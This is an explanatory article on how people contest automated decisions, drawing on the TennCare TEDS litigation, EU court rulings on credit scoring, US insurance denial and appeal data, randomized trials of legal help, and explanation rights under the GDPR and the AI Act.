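# Ombudsmen, advocates and technical experts for people harmed by automated decisions

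## Automated decisions and the people who help contest them

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that a human makes based mainly on software's output. Government agencies use them to grant and stop benefits, lenders to approve loans, employers to screen job applications, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. Some of these decisions are wrong. The affected person can complain or appeal alone, or turn to an ombudsman, an advocate, a technical expert or a court. How much any of them can achieve depends on how the software reached its result and how much of that process the affected person gets to see.

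### From the online form to the refusal letter

In September 2019 Carlissa Caudill, a Tennessee woman with advanced lung disease, applied online for TennCare, the state's version of Medicaid (US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities). She received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit that automatically qualifies people in Tennessee for TennCare. But TennCare refused her, saying she did not fit any eligibility group. She applied again on 30 September and got the same answer. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee set out this chronology in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024).

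Her form went into TEDS, an eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte built for the state. TEDS combines what applicants enter with data from state and federal agencies, then applies coded "business rules" to determine which of several dozen categories, each with its own limits, an applicant fits. The rules consider factors such as income, age, disability and whether the applicant is a parent. No human has to review the case, which often helps applicants because TEDS can approve them overnight. The two older systems it replaced could not decide anything automatically. But the rules can use only the data they receive. The court found systemic errors in how TEDS handled people whose eligibility depended on receiving SSI, now or in the past, and gave Caudill's case as an example of the wrong results.

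TEDS then generated the letter, as it does every notice, from a template and a series of if-then statements, such as one that adds a particular paragraph if the result is a refusal. The stock text for a refusal included the sentence "We looked at the facts we have for you", whether or not TEDS had loaded the relevant facts. An earlier letter ending Caudill's existing cover cited a 95-page collection of eligibility rules instead of the one rule she had supposedly failed to meet. TennCare sent letters with that citation to more than 179,000 people. One of its directors admitted at trial that federal law required a specific citation.

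On 17 October the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, wrote to TennCare that Caudill received SSI and asked why the agency did not recognise it. On 6 November staff confirmed that she received SSI, and TennCare restored her cover and backdated it.

### Rules, scores and learned models

TEDS applies fixed rules. Most automated systems in the Australian federal government do too, according to a description cited in the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. A typical one calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Anyone who has the formula and the right data can repeat the calculation, which makes decisions based on fixed rules the easiest automated decisions to check.

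A statistical score turns facts about a person into an estimate of something nobody can observe yet, such as whether they will pay their bills. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because it considered the customer's credit standing too low, based on an automated assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which described it in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Although the operator had refused the contract, Dun & Bradstreet had the duty to explain the assessment.

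In a simple score, a person sets or can read the weight of each fact, such as the points added for income or deducted for a missed payment. A machine-learning model works out its own pattern from past cases, which may involve too many interacting numbers for anyone to follow. The two categories overlap, since many scores now come from machine learning. In both, the last step is usually a cut-off. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write it as a formula in which the answer is yes if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for the facts on file, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability, and τ for the threshold the decision-maker chose.

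Any of the symbols may be the source of a mistake. The facts on file may be wrong, the model may misjudge what those facts imply, or the threshold may be unreasonable. A decision can also misjudge a person without any of these mistakes. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above 80%, and each applicant in a group has a true chance of 73%. The bank refuses them all, although about 73 in every hundred would have repaid. The model made no error, yet most of the refusals misjudged the applicant. Freiesleben and his co-authors count such a decision as open to challenge on the bank's own principles, because the bank aims to lend to people who repay. Before a loan is made, though, it is hard to prove that the applicant would repay it.

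*Automated Decision Making* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025), the Australian federal ombudsman's guide for agencies, lists systems that make decisions, systems that recommend a decision to an official, and systems that only summarise a file or match data from elsewhere. Having an official sign off on the decision does not make it easier to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that an official can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so the affected person has to understand both the software and what the official did with it.

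Another TennCare member, Patrick Guyton, got a notice in 2023 that his coverage would soon end. An employee had looked for a disability marker only in the "normal place" on the TEDS screen and had not found it. Nominally, a human made that mistake. An agency may still insist that its staff reach their own conclusions when they use a software score. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that when a trivial change to the input moves the score a long way, the agency should explain why the score is so sensitive if it influenced the official, or why the agency uses the software at all if it did not.

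The decision-maker, meaning the agency or company legally answerable for the decision, remains responsible for it, whoever built the software. The Tennessee court held that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers", as quoted in *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), which was written for one of the organisations that brought the case. Often the first difficulty is finding out that software played any part. In October 2025 OAIC staff searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and found that four disclosed in their required public information that they did so. Some of the others may not use that authority, but a member of the public has no easy way to tell.

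### Contesting, recourse and explanation

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should be changed, whereas recourse is what a person could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. That advice is useful if the rejection was sound, but if the software misread the CV, the applicant spends months making up for the software's error.

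People seeking recourse treat the decision as valid, as Freiesleben and colleagues put it, while people contesting it start from the possibility that it is not. They also need different information, because recourse depends on things a person can change, such as savings or qualifications, while a discrimination challenge usually depends on things they cannot, such as race or age. A lender can therefore truthfully say that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan without mentioning that a different age would have done so too. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contesting as adversarial because the company that holds the information may have good reason to withhold the damaging part.

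After TennCare closed Caudill's first appeal and ended her cover, a call-centre worker suggested that she reapply. She did so twice, and each application ended in the same false finding. She had been eligible throughout, so she had nothing to change. The first useful thing a helper can do is probably to work out whether the refusal was correct, because a person who was correctly refused will do better with recourse than with an appeal.

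A person cannot tell from an explanation alone which situation they are in. Stewart imagines a woman whom a lender turns down for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows the reason but cannot check that the lender had her data right, test whether a correction would change the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, add that even someone with a good explanation still needs a way to object and a process for reviewing the decision.

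Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A helper who aims only to trigger a review needs far less evidence than one who has to prove from outside the agency that the decision was wrong. In its letter to TennCare, the Tennessee Justice Center stated one fact and asked the agency to look into it. That was enough to trigger a review, and the agency's own check supplied the rest of the evidence.

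### Four kinds of help

An ombudsman is an independent, impartial official or body that investigates complaints and recommends or, in some schemes, orders a remedy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal office, describes its task as "independent and impartial consideration of complaints" in its *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission*. In August 2025 it reported on automatic decisions that had cancelled welfare recipients' income support without anyone considering their circumstances. *Automation*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, presents the report's recommendations as lessons for all agencies. Ombudsmen typically use individual complaints to advise the whole system in this way.

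An advocate, who need not be a lawyer, takes the affected person's side and helps them complain or appeal. The Tennessee Justice Center wrote letters, filed appeals and followed up with officials by phone and email for several of the people in the TennCare case. It also sues on behalf of large groups, as its *Litigation* page describes.

A technical expert works out what the software did. Caudill did not need one because she knew the missing fact, but DiJuana Davis did not know what had gone wrong in her case. When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, the new system merged her family with another that had the same case number in the old system. Letters went to the wrong address, nobody answered them, and TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She found out when she phoned, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. Someone who understands how one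 database feeds another could trace that error. Davis could hardly have guessed it, and according to the court, TennCare itself had no way of knowing which households it had sorted wrongly. An advocate, an ombudsman, a court or the agency can call on a technical expert.

A tribunal or court hears both parties and gives a ruling that binds them, but somebody has to bring the case and supply the evidence. The TennCare plaintiffs sued in 2020, went to trial in November 2023 and won on most of their issues in August 2024, with the remedy still to be settled. The Tennessee Justice Center lists the case as ongoing. The center's letter for Caudill worked in under three weeks, but it helped one person, while the lawsuit covers nearly everyone who has lost TennCare coverage since March 2019.

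One official would have trouble serving as both ombudsman and advocate, as Caudill's file shows. TennCare had sent her a questionnaire with no question about SSI. She answered "no" to everything except a question about treatment for breast or cervical cancer, where she answered "yes" and wrote in the margin about her lungs. Later, she did not reply when TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she thought it had made. An advocate would lead with the SSI payments and mention the form only if it helped her case. An ombudsman, who must be impartial, has to ask both sides whether her answers contributed to the error and report the result even if it hurts her. Caudill could therefore speak freely about the muddled form to an advocate, but could not expect an ombudsman to keep it quiet. The agency also has less reason to open its files to an ombudsman, or to accept a finding, if the same person is arguing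 the complainant's case.

### Five points where a challenge can fail

Stewart, whose paper also surveys 168 legal cases, sorts the obstacles into five types as a framework for finding where a challenge fails. Stewart does not claim to have measured which obstacle is most common in everyday life.

1. **No reasons.** An employer rejects an application and does not say why. The applicant cannot tell whether there is anything to contest.

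2. **Reasons without evidence.** The person hears a reason but cannot check it. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions changes someone's Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, it overwrites the payment statement in their online account. According to CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2024), from the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, claimants then cannot compare the original decision with the amended one.

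3. **Evidence without a forum.** A platform removes a post and supplies the time of removal, but offers no way to appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users which found that some platforms had no review process at all.

4. **A forum without standards.** An appeal exists, but nobody outside can tell what would win it. TennCare came close to this with late appeals. Its written policy accepted "the letter never reached me" as a good reason for missing a deadline, while staff followed an unwritten policy of turning such people away, as Grusin and Edwards recount.

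5. **Standards without a remedy.** The person wins and nothing changes. Stewart's example is a credit bureau that admits an error and leaves the record as it was.

Real cases are less orderly than Stewart's pipeline, in which each of these stages depends on the one before. Caudill never received a proper reason or saw the data behind it, and TennCare had closed her first appeal because it said she had not supplied the facts it needed. She still got her cover back, because a second appeal was open and an advocate knew which fact to send. The remedy was only partial, because TennCare could backdate her insurance but could not undo the two months in which she had avoided care that her doctor had told her to get.

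## How far people get with and without help

Caudill had an appeal open, but most refusals are never appealed. The fullest public counts come from US health insurance, where the federal government requires some insurers to report how many claims they deny and what happens when patients appeal.

### How few denials reach an appeal

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people buy their own insurance. In 2024 the insurers offering these plans denied about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of such claims. Patients asked insurers to reconsider at least 262,982 of these denials, or roughly 3 in 1,000, a step called internal review.

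KFF reports that the insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed, although its published totals (165,863 upheld out of 262,982) give 63%, and it does not explain the difference. Patients who lose an appeal can sometimes ask for an external review by an independent expert. At least 5,881 claims went to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials.

KFF writes "at least" because the government blanks out any count below ten. For the same reason, KFF could not calculate how often the external reviewers sided with the insurer. The data also leave out state-run marketplaces, insurers that have since left the site, refusals to approve treatment in advance, and employers' plans, which cover most Americans under 65. A denied claim drops out of the 85 million if the insurer pays it after the doctor resubmits it, but it still counts as denied if the doctor files a new claim and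 the insurer pays that one instead. The published totals can also change, as when KFF updated *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025) in March 2026 after the government corrected the underlying data.

These 85 million denials are of every kind, and the data do not show how many of them software made. Insurers process claims with automated systems that KFF describes as largely unknown to the public. Where insurers gave a reason, it was most often "other" (36%) or administrative (25%), a category that includes duplicate claims and missing paperwork. Only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needed the care. The figures are therefore a guide to how people respond to refusals in general, but they cannot show whether people contest automated refusals more or less often than others.

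Surveys of people show much higher rates of challenge than counts of claims do. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults. About one in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended to them or a family member, and about half of those had challenged the refusal. Among people who challenged a refusal to pay for care they had already received, a third got the bill reduced or cancelled.

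The figures of half of people and 3 in 1,000 claims can both be right, because one illness can produce many claims, and a patient may never hear about a duplicate that the insurer rejected. People also remember the refusals that had consequences for them, and much of what they do about a refusal never becomes a formal appeal. *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims* (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023) draws on a KFF survey of 3,605 insured adults in early 2023. Among those who had had a claim denied, 84% had done something about their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer or asking a doctor for help, but only 15% had filed a formal appeal. External review normally comes after a formal internal one, so someone who spends a month on the phone may be no closer to an independent reviewer.

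Many people do not know that they can go further. In the same KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, the group in the appeal figures above, 34% knew they had this right. People who told the Commonwealth Fund they had not appealed often thought it would make no difference or did not know whom to contact. Oscar, a man in his thirties in one of its focus groups, paid for his lab tests because he was busy and afraid an unpaid bill might hurt his credit.

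People who stop appealing have not always given up a good case. Federal rules limit external review to denials based on medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund, so many patients who lose an internal review have no further appeal. Others will have accepted a correct denial once it was explained to them.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People who reach an independent reviewer often win. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed 51,394 external reviews of insurance denials completed in New York State between May 2019 and December 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*). The reviewers, who include doctors with no tie to the insurer, overturned 46.7% of the denials in whole or in part. The rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025.

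An overturn rate of about half does not show that about half of all denials are wrong, because reviewers see only the denials that patients appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 50. The overturn rate is 50%, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,900 denials. Even if every reviewer's decision was correct, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 50 to 9,950, or 0.5% to 99.5% of the total.

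Everything depends on who appeals. Each row below describes an insurer with the same 10,000 denials, 100 appeals and 50 reversals.

| Wrong denials | Wrong denials that patients appeal | Correct denials that patients appeal | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 9,500 (0.5%) | 50% |
| 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50% |
| 8,000 | 50 of 8,000 (0.6%) | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 50% |

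We would expect the top row if patients and their doctors can tell wrong denials from correct ones and concentrate on appealing the wrong ones. The middle row, where people appeal more or less at random, is the only one in which the overturn rate equals the error rate. The bottom row is more surprising, but it could occur if wrong denials fall mainly on people who are too ill or too poor to fight them. There is some reason to worry that they do. UMass Amherst's *Low income patients experience greatest financial burden from health insurance claim denials* reports Michal Horny's finding that people with higher incomes were more likely to get a denied claim reversed. An earlier study by Horny and co-authors found that insurers were 43% more likely to deny low-income patients' claims for preventive care.

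A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the insurer made an error. Bruch and colleagues assumed that the reviewer was right, but Bruch told Clark that reviewers may see information the insurer never had, so the denial may have been reasonable given what the insurer knew. Ayesha Rahim, a co-author, said the type of case that reaches external review could explain the overturn rates, and that the team could not tell without a comparison group.

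The overturn rate rose from 38% to 52.5%. Over the same period, the number of appeals grew from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025. The study's cases begin on 31 May 2019, so the 2019 count apparently covers only seven months, and the monthly number of appeals grew by about half. If the extra appeals had come from people with weaker cases, the overturn rate should have fallen, so its rise is modest evidence that denials got worse. Bruch and colleagues wrote that oversight of insurers "may not be functioning as intended" (quoted in Healthcare Dive). But patients and doctors may instead have got better at writing appeals. Few denials reach an external reviewer. The campaign group People's Action Institute (2025) counted over 59 million denials a year in New York, which would put the share at about one in 6,000.

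Overturn rates vary too much between programmes for any one of them to serve as a general error rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers the privately run version of the US insurance programme for older people. It reports that patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve care in advance, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed. Both rates were far higher than in the marketplace plans, though the marketplace figures concern bills for care already given. By contrast, *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that patients who appealed over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, seldom won at independent review. By 2025 about half of the failed appeals involved prescriptions for unapproved uses. The paper's data could not show whether the refusals were appropriate,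 and an overturn rate alone, whether high or low, does not settle that.

To estimate how many denials are wrong, independent experts would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The overturn rate is still useful to someone deciding whether to appeal, because it shows how often people with cases strong enough to reach that stage have won. In New York, they have won about as often as they lost.

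### What people can challenge on their own

Yurrita and her colleagues in the Netherlands have twice asked lay people what they would want to challenge about an automated decision. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a mock letter from their own city that warned them about an illegal holiday rental and a possible penalty of up to €21,750, and disclosed that officials had used an AI system. The system was modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use, which would have scored reports from neighbours and rental platforms to help officials decide which to investigate.

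The interviewers then handed over an information sheet that explained where the system's data came from and listed what had raised the property's score. The street code added 3.87, whether the report was anonymous added 2.5, and floor area, number of rooms and a few other features added smaller amounts.

All 21 wanted above all to know why the city had picked them, and the list did not tell them. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. They wanted to hear which rule they had broken and what the proof was. Owners with a licence knew they would respond by producing it. Owners who had never rented the place out had nothing to produce, and some began to question the software only when they imagined themselves in this position.

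How far people would take a challenge to the city's decision depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little would dispute whether the decision was correct, whether the city had proof, and whether it could lawfully use AI at all. Those who knew somewhat more added bias, discrimination and privacy, but were often unsure how to turn these into an argument. Only people who had worked on fairness in AI thought of challenging the weights in the explanation, the choice of data, or how the city had built the model. People who worked with AI in other ways had the same doubts as the middle group.

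Five of the interviewees came from computer science, four came from engineering and four had a legal background. They were reacting to an imaginary penalty over a video call. A real fine might motivate people to find out more, but most of those who get one will start with less knowledge than this group. Many of the interviewees wanted a third party with both legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them. One described this as "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". They were also more willing to challenge the software as a group than alone. Twenty recipients comparing letters might be able to tell a one-off mistake from a pattern, which one recipient alone cannot do.

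A right to appeal does little to make people feel they have a say, at least when they read about it in a written scenario. In an earlier experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an account of a bank refusing a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. The researchers randomly varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a bank employee checked uncertain cases, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Kim either had no way to contest it, could object and send more information, or could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision.

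Explanations made the bank's information seem fairer, and a right to contest made its procedure seem fairer. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. Participants also rated whether Kim had a voice in the process, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 with no way to contest, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome stayed below −1 throughout. These scores come from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were reading about somebody else, but the results suggest that people can see a procedure as fairer while still doubting that it gives them any power. The experiment did not test whether an appeal would have succeeded.

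They may be right to doubt it, depending on what went wrong. Without help, people can usually check and correct the facts on file, but not the model's estimate or the threshold. They know their own income, address and disability, and often have a document to prove it. Caudill's SSI payments were a fact of this kind, and so is a landlord's licence. DiJuana Davis was one exception. She could have described her household accurately, but she had no way of seeing that TEDS had merged it with another.

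A rejected borrower who thinks the bank's cut-off is too strict needs to know how often people with similar scores repay. Only the lender could have those records, and if it has always refused such people, nobody has them. Bias is just as hard to show from a single person's file, because showing it requires comparing the model's mistakes across groups of people. The owner whose street code added 3.87 to the score might well suspect that the city was targeting the neighbourhood, but would need inspection results from other streets to prove it. An explanation of the owner's score does not include those results, even if it shows what would have changed the score.

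Many people would most like to argue about the model's inner workings. In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 58 people what they would contest about a loan refusal, and 28 named the factors behind the decision and the weight each carried.

Disputes over medical necessity fall somewhere in between. Patients know their symptoms but cannot easily argue with an insurer's clinical criteria, while their doctors can. Nathan, another member of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, tried to overturn a refusal to pay for his wife's genetic tests during her cancer treatment. He asked eight people at the companies involved and got eight different answers. The insurer agreed to cover part of the cost after the couple's oncologist sent in more information. This counts as a patient's appeal, but the decisive information came from an expert. Some of the New York reversals presumably happened the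 same way.

### What trials of legal help have found

Comparing people who had a helper with people who did not is an unreliable way to measure what the helper adds, again because the two groups may differ in other ways. Determined people are more likely to look for a lawyer, and lawyers may prefer cases they can win, which can make help look more effective than it is. Help can also look less effective than it is if people seek it only when they are in serious trouble. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of earlier American studies of legal representation in civil cases and considered only two believable, both of which had randomly chosen who was offered a lawyer.

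One of the two took place in New York City's Housing Court, where landlords had lawyers in up to 98% of cases and tenants in as few as 12%. Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, 2001) recruited low-income tenants in 1993 and 1994 while they stood in line at the clerk's office to answer claims for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that each tenant faced eviction and could benefit from help. A research assistant then handed the lawyer an envelope with a card inside. If the card was marked "control", the tenant went back to the same place in line. Otherwise, the project was supposed to assign the tenant a volunteer lawyer, who was usually not a housing specialist but would get training and support from legal aid staff. Each group had 134 tenants, and the judges did not know who was in the study.

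The court ruled against 52% of the control group and about 32% of the tenants assigned to get a lawyer. Part of the difference came from tenants who failed to appear or defaulted, which 28% of the control group did, compared with 16% of the lawyer group. Tenants in the lawyer group also got more orders for repairs and rent reductions. Their cases took longer, about 111 days instead of 82, but led to fewer attempts to reopen the case after judgment.

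The 20-point gap understates the effect of having a lawyer, because only 75 of the 134 tenants in the group offered lawyers got one, and five in the control group found their own. The usual correction divides the gap in results by the gap in the share of people with lawyers, which gives 20 ÷ (56% − 4%), or about 38 points. It assumes that the offer made no difference to tenants whose representation it did not change. Seron and colleagues' own figures are 22% for tenants with a lawyer and 51% for those without, a gap of 29 points.

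The city later began offering free lawyers to low-income tenants, area by area. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* used this gradual rollout to study cases from 2016 to 2019, and found that tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer eviction warrants and smaller money judgments. Lawyers were not assigned at random this time, so the evidence is weaker, but the results are similar to those from a quarter of a century earlier.

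Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial, which prompted their review of the earlier studies, had a very different result. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, let them choose at random which of 207 people with disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts it would offer to help. In these appeals, a state judge hears the case from scratch. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but it delayed the decision, by 16 days on average according to J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial.

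With 207 people in two groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit. Greiner and Pattanayak say only that a large benefit is unlikely. The offer of free legal help clearly delayed decisions, though, and the delay probably did harm, which nobody seems to have expected. The state had wrongly refused about a third of the bureau's clients, who would eventually win, and a later decision probably left them without money for longer.

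Greiner and Pattanayak propose three explanations. The people who sought the bureau's help may have been unusually capable and motivated. The judges may have been good at dealing with claimants who had no lawyer. The disputes may have been simple enough for people to handle themselves. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations, and all three may be partly true.

Each of them is a contrast with the Housing Court. Seron and colleagues picked tenants out of a line, and more than a quarter of the control group went on to default, a mistake that even an average lawyer can prevent. The tenants faced landlords' lawyers and a complicated set of rent controls and housing rules. The unemployment claimants had sought out a law clinic themselves, in a system where people already did fairly well. Across Massachusetts, claimants won 47% of the appeals they started and 75% of those their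 employers started, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. The judges' approach is probably the weakest of the three explanations for the disagreement, because the Housing Court trial used three judges known for being fair and willing to help tenants without lawyers, and lawyers still made a large difference there.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a further trial, which compared limited help with full representation for people facing eviction in a Massachusetts District Court. Almost all of them got some help from a lawyer, such as drafting a formal answer to the landlord's claim, and some were randomly chosen to be offered full representation as well. Tenants with that offer did better, according to a summary by LegalAidResearch, so limited help was no substitute for a lawyer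 who stayed with the case, at least in that court. The lawyers there had sought out clients early, screened them, and fought aggressively. The routine was very different in a Housing Court where a parallel trial took place, according to slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy. Tenants who arrived for their hearing there went straight to a housing specialist, who looked into the dispute and pressed both sides to settle. A lawyer may have less to add when a court official already does some of the same work.

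None of these trials involved an automated decision, and none of the lawyers had to find a fault in software. Their results apply most easily to cases about a wrong fact. The unemployment trial suggests that full representation may add little, and could slow things down, when the affected person knows the fact, has already appealed and faces a reviewer who will check it. A short letter like the one for Caudill may be enough. In disputes about a threshold or a biased model, the decision-maker has the specialists and the records, much as the landlords had the lawyers. The New York result gives some reason to expect help to matter more in these disputes, but this is an analogy, and the help would have to include technical skills that no trial has tested.

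The trials also leave out people who don't appeal, the largest group in the insurance figures: 997 of every 1,000 marketplace denials are not appealed. The tenants in Seron and colleagues' trial were already at the courthouse, and the claimants in Greiner and Pattanayak's had already sought help. To find out what help could do for people who don't appeal, researchers would have to offer it to a random selection of people when their claims are denied, then count how many appeal and how many win.

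## Getting the reasons and the records

The landlords in the Dutch interviews wanted to know which rule they had broken and what proof the city had. Many people who get a refusal have a legal right to this kind of information, usually for free, though their rights vary widely by country and type of decision. The decision-maker can take months to answer, and the deadline for an appeal may pass in the meantime.

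### Five steps and a good request

An affected person or an advocate can take these steps in order, and one letter can cover the first four.

1. Ask whether software made the decision, or produced a score, flag or recommendation that an official used, and who supplied it.
2. Ask for the reasons, including the rule or cut-off that the person failed to meet.
3. Ask for a copy of the personal data behind the decision and for the software's output.
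4. Ask someone with the power to change the decision to review it, and send that reviewer any corrections.
5. Record every deadline, beginning with the one for an appeal.

People should note the deadlines on the day the refusal arrives. A Universal Credit claimant in the UK normally has one month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision. The department also has a month to answer a request for data, or three if the request is complex, so a claimant who waits for the data could miss the deadline by two months. It is usually safer to challenge the decision at once with whatever the person already knows, and send the rest later.

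A vague request is easy to answer vaguely. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer groups, says an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used about the person, and how it got from the data to the result. The questions below are based on this list, and an advocate can put them in a letter.

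| Question | Evasive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Did software score, rank or flag me, and who supplied it? | "Our staff use a range of tools." | Ask for a yes or no about this decision, and the supplier's name. |
| Which rule or cut-off did I fail to meet? | "You did not meet our criteria." | Ask which criterion, and what would have met it. |
| What data about me did you use? | A link to the privacy policy | Ask for the actual entries, with the source and date of each. |
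| What was the output, and what threshold did you apply? | "Our scoring is confidential." | Ask which legal exemption applies, and to which part. |
| Would the result change if you corrected this fact? | "We consider many factors." | Name the fact and the corrected value again. |
| Who reviewed the decision, and what did they look at? | "A colleague has confirmed the outcome." | Ask whether the colleague saw the new evidence and could have changed the result. |

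The most useful question is probably whether correcting a fact would change the decision, because neither side has to understand the whole model to ask or answer it. If the answer is yes, the person has a strong case for a review.

### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports most of these questions. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. A score about a person is personal data, so they can ask for it even if an official made the final decision. When software decides alone and the effects are serious, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

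Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that makes such decisions under a contract, or with the person's consent, must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Government agencies more often rely on a specific statute, which must include its own safeguards.

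The word "solely" in Article 22 once left a gap when one company calculated a score and another used it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA could say it had not made the loan decision, and the lender could say a human had made it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, as Noguera explains in *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*. An advocate should therefore write to both companies. Stewart points out that the ruling did not settle whether the person may test the score.

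Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that lets the person, in the words of the court's press release, "understand and challenge the automated decision". A mathematical formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. That leaves room for the selective answers that Huang and Grote warn about, so it is best to ask about a specific fact.

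The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers the right to ask for a human to explain and review a credit check that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part in the check. National laws were due to apply this right from 20 November 2026. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation should contain, but notes that not everyone agrees. When an online platform removes someone's posts or account, the Digital Services Act requires it to give a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation.

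### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some people whom the GDPR does not. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human took part, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on a European Commission website, gives the current text.

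Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in recruitment, education, credit and public benefits, but excludes those used for critical infrastructure. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first wherever it applies, which would make Article 86 most useful when an official had real influence on the decision.

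In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, and commentators disagree about how this affected Article 86. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the article's practical reach follows the new timetable, which sets a date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) says that the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

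The legal text supports the second reading on the date. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't change when it takes effect, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave consumers the same date before the amendment.

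A company could still resist a request by arguing that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, don't apply until then. That argument seems weak, since Article 86 refers to a list that is already public.

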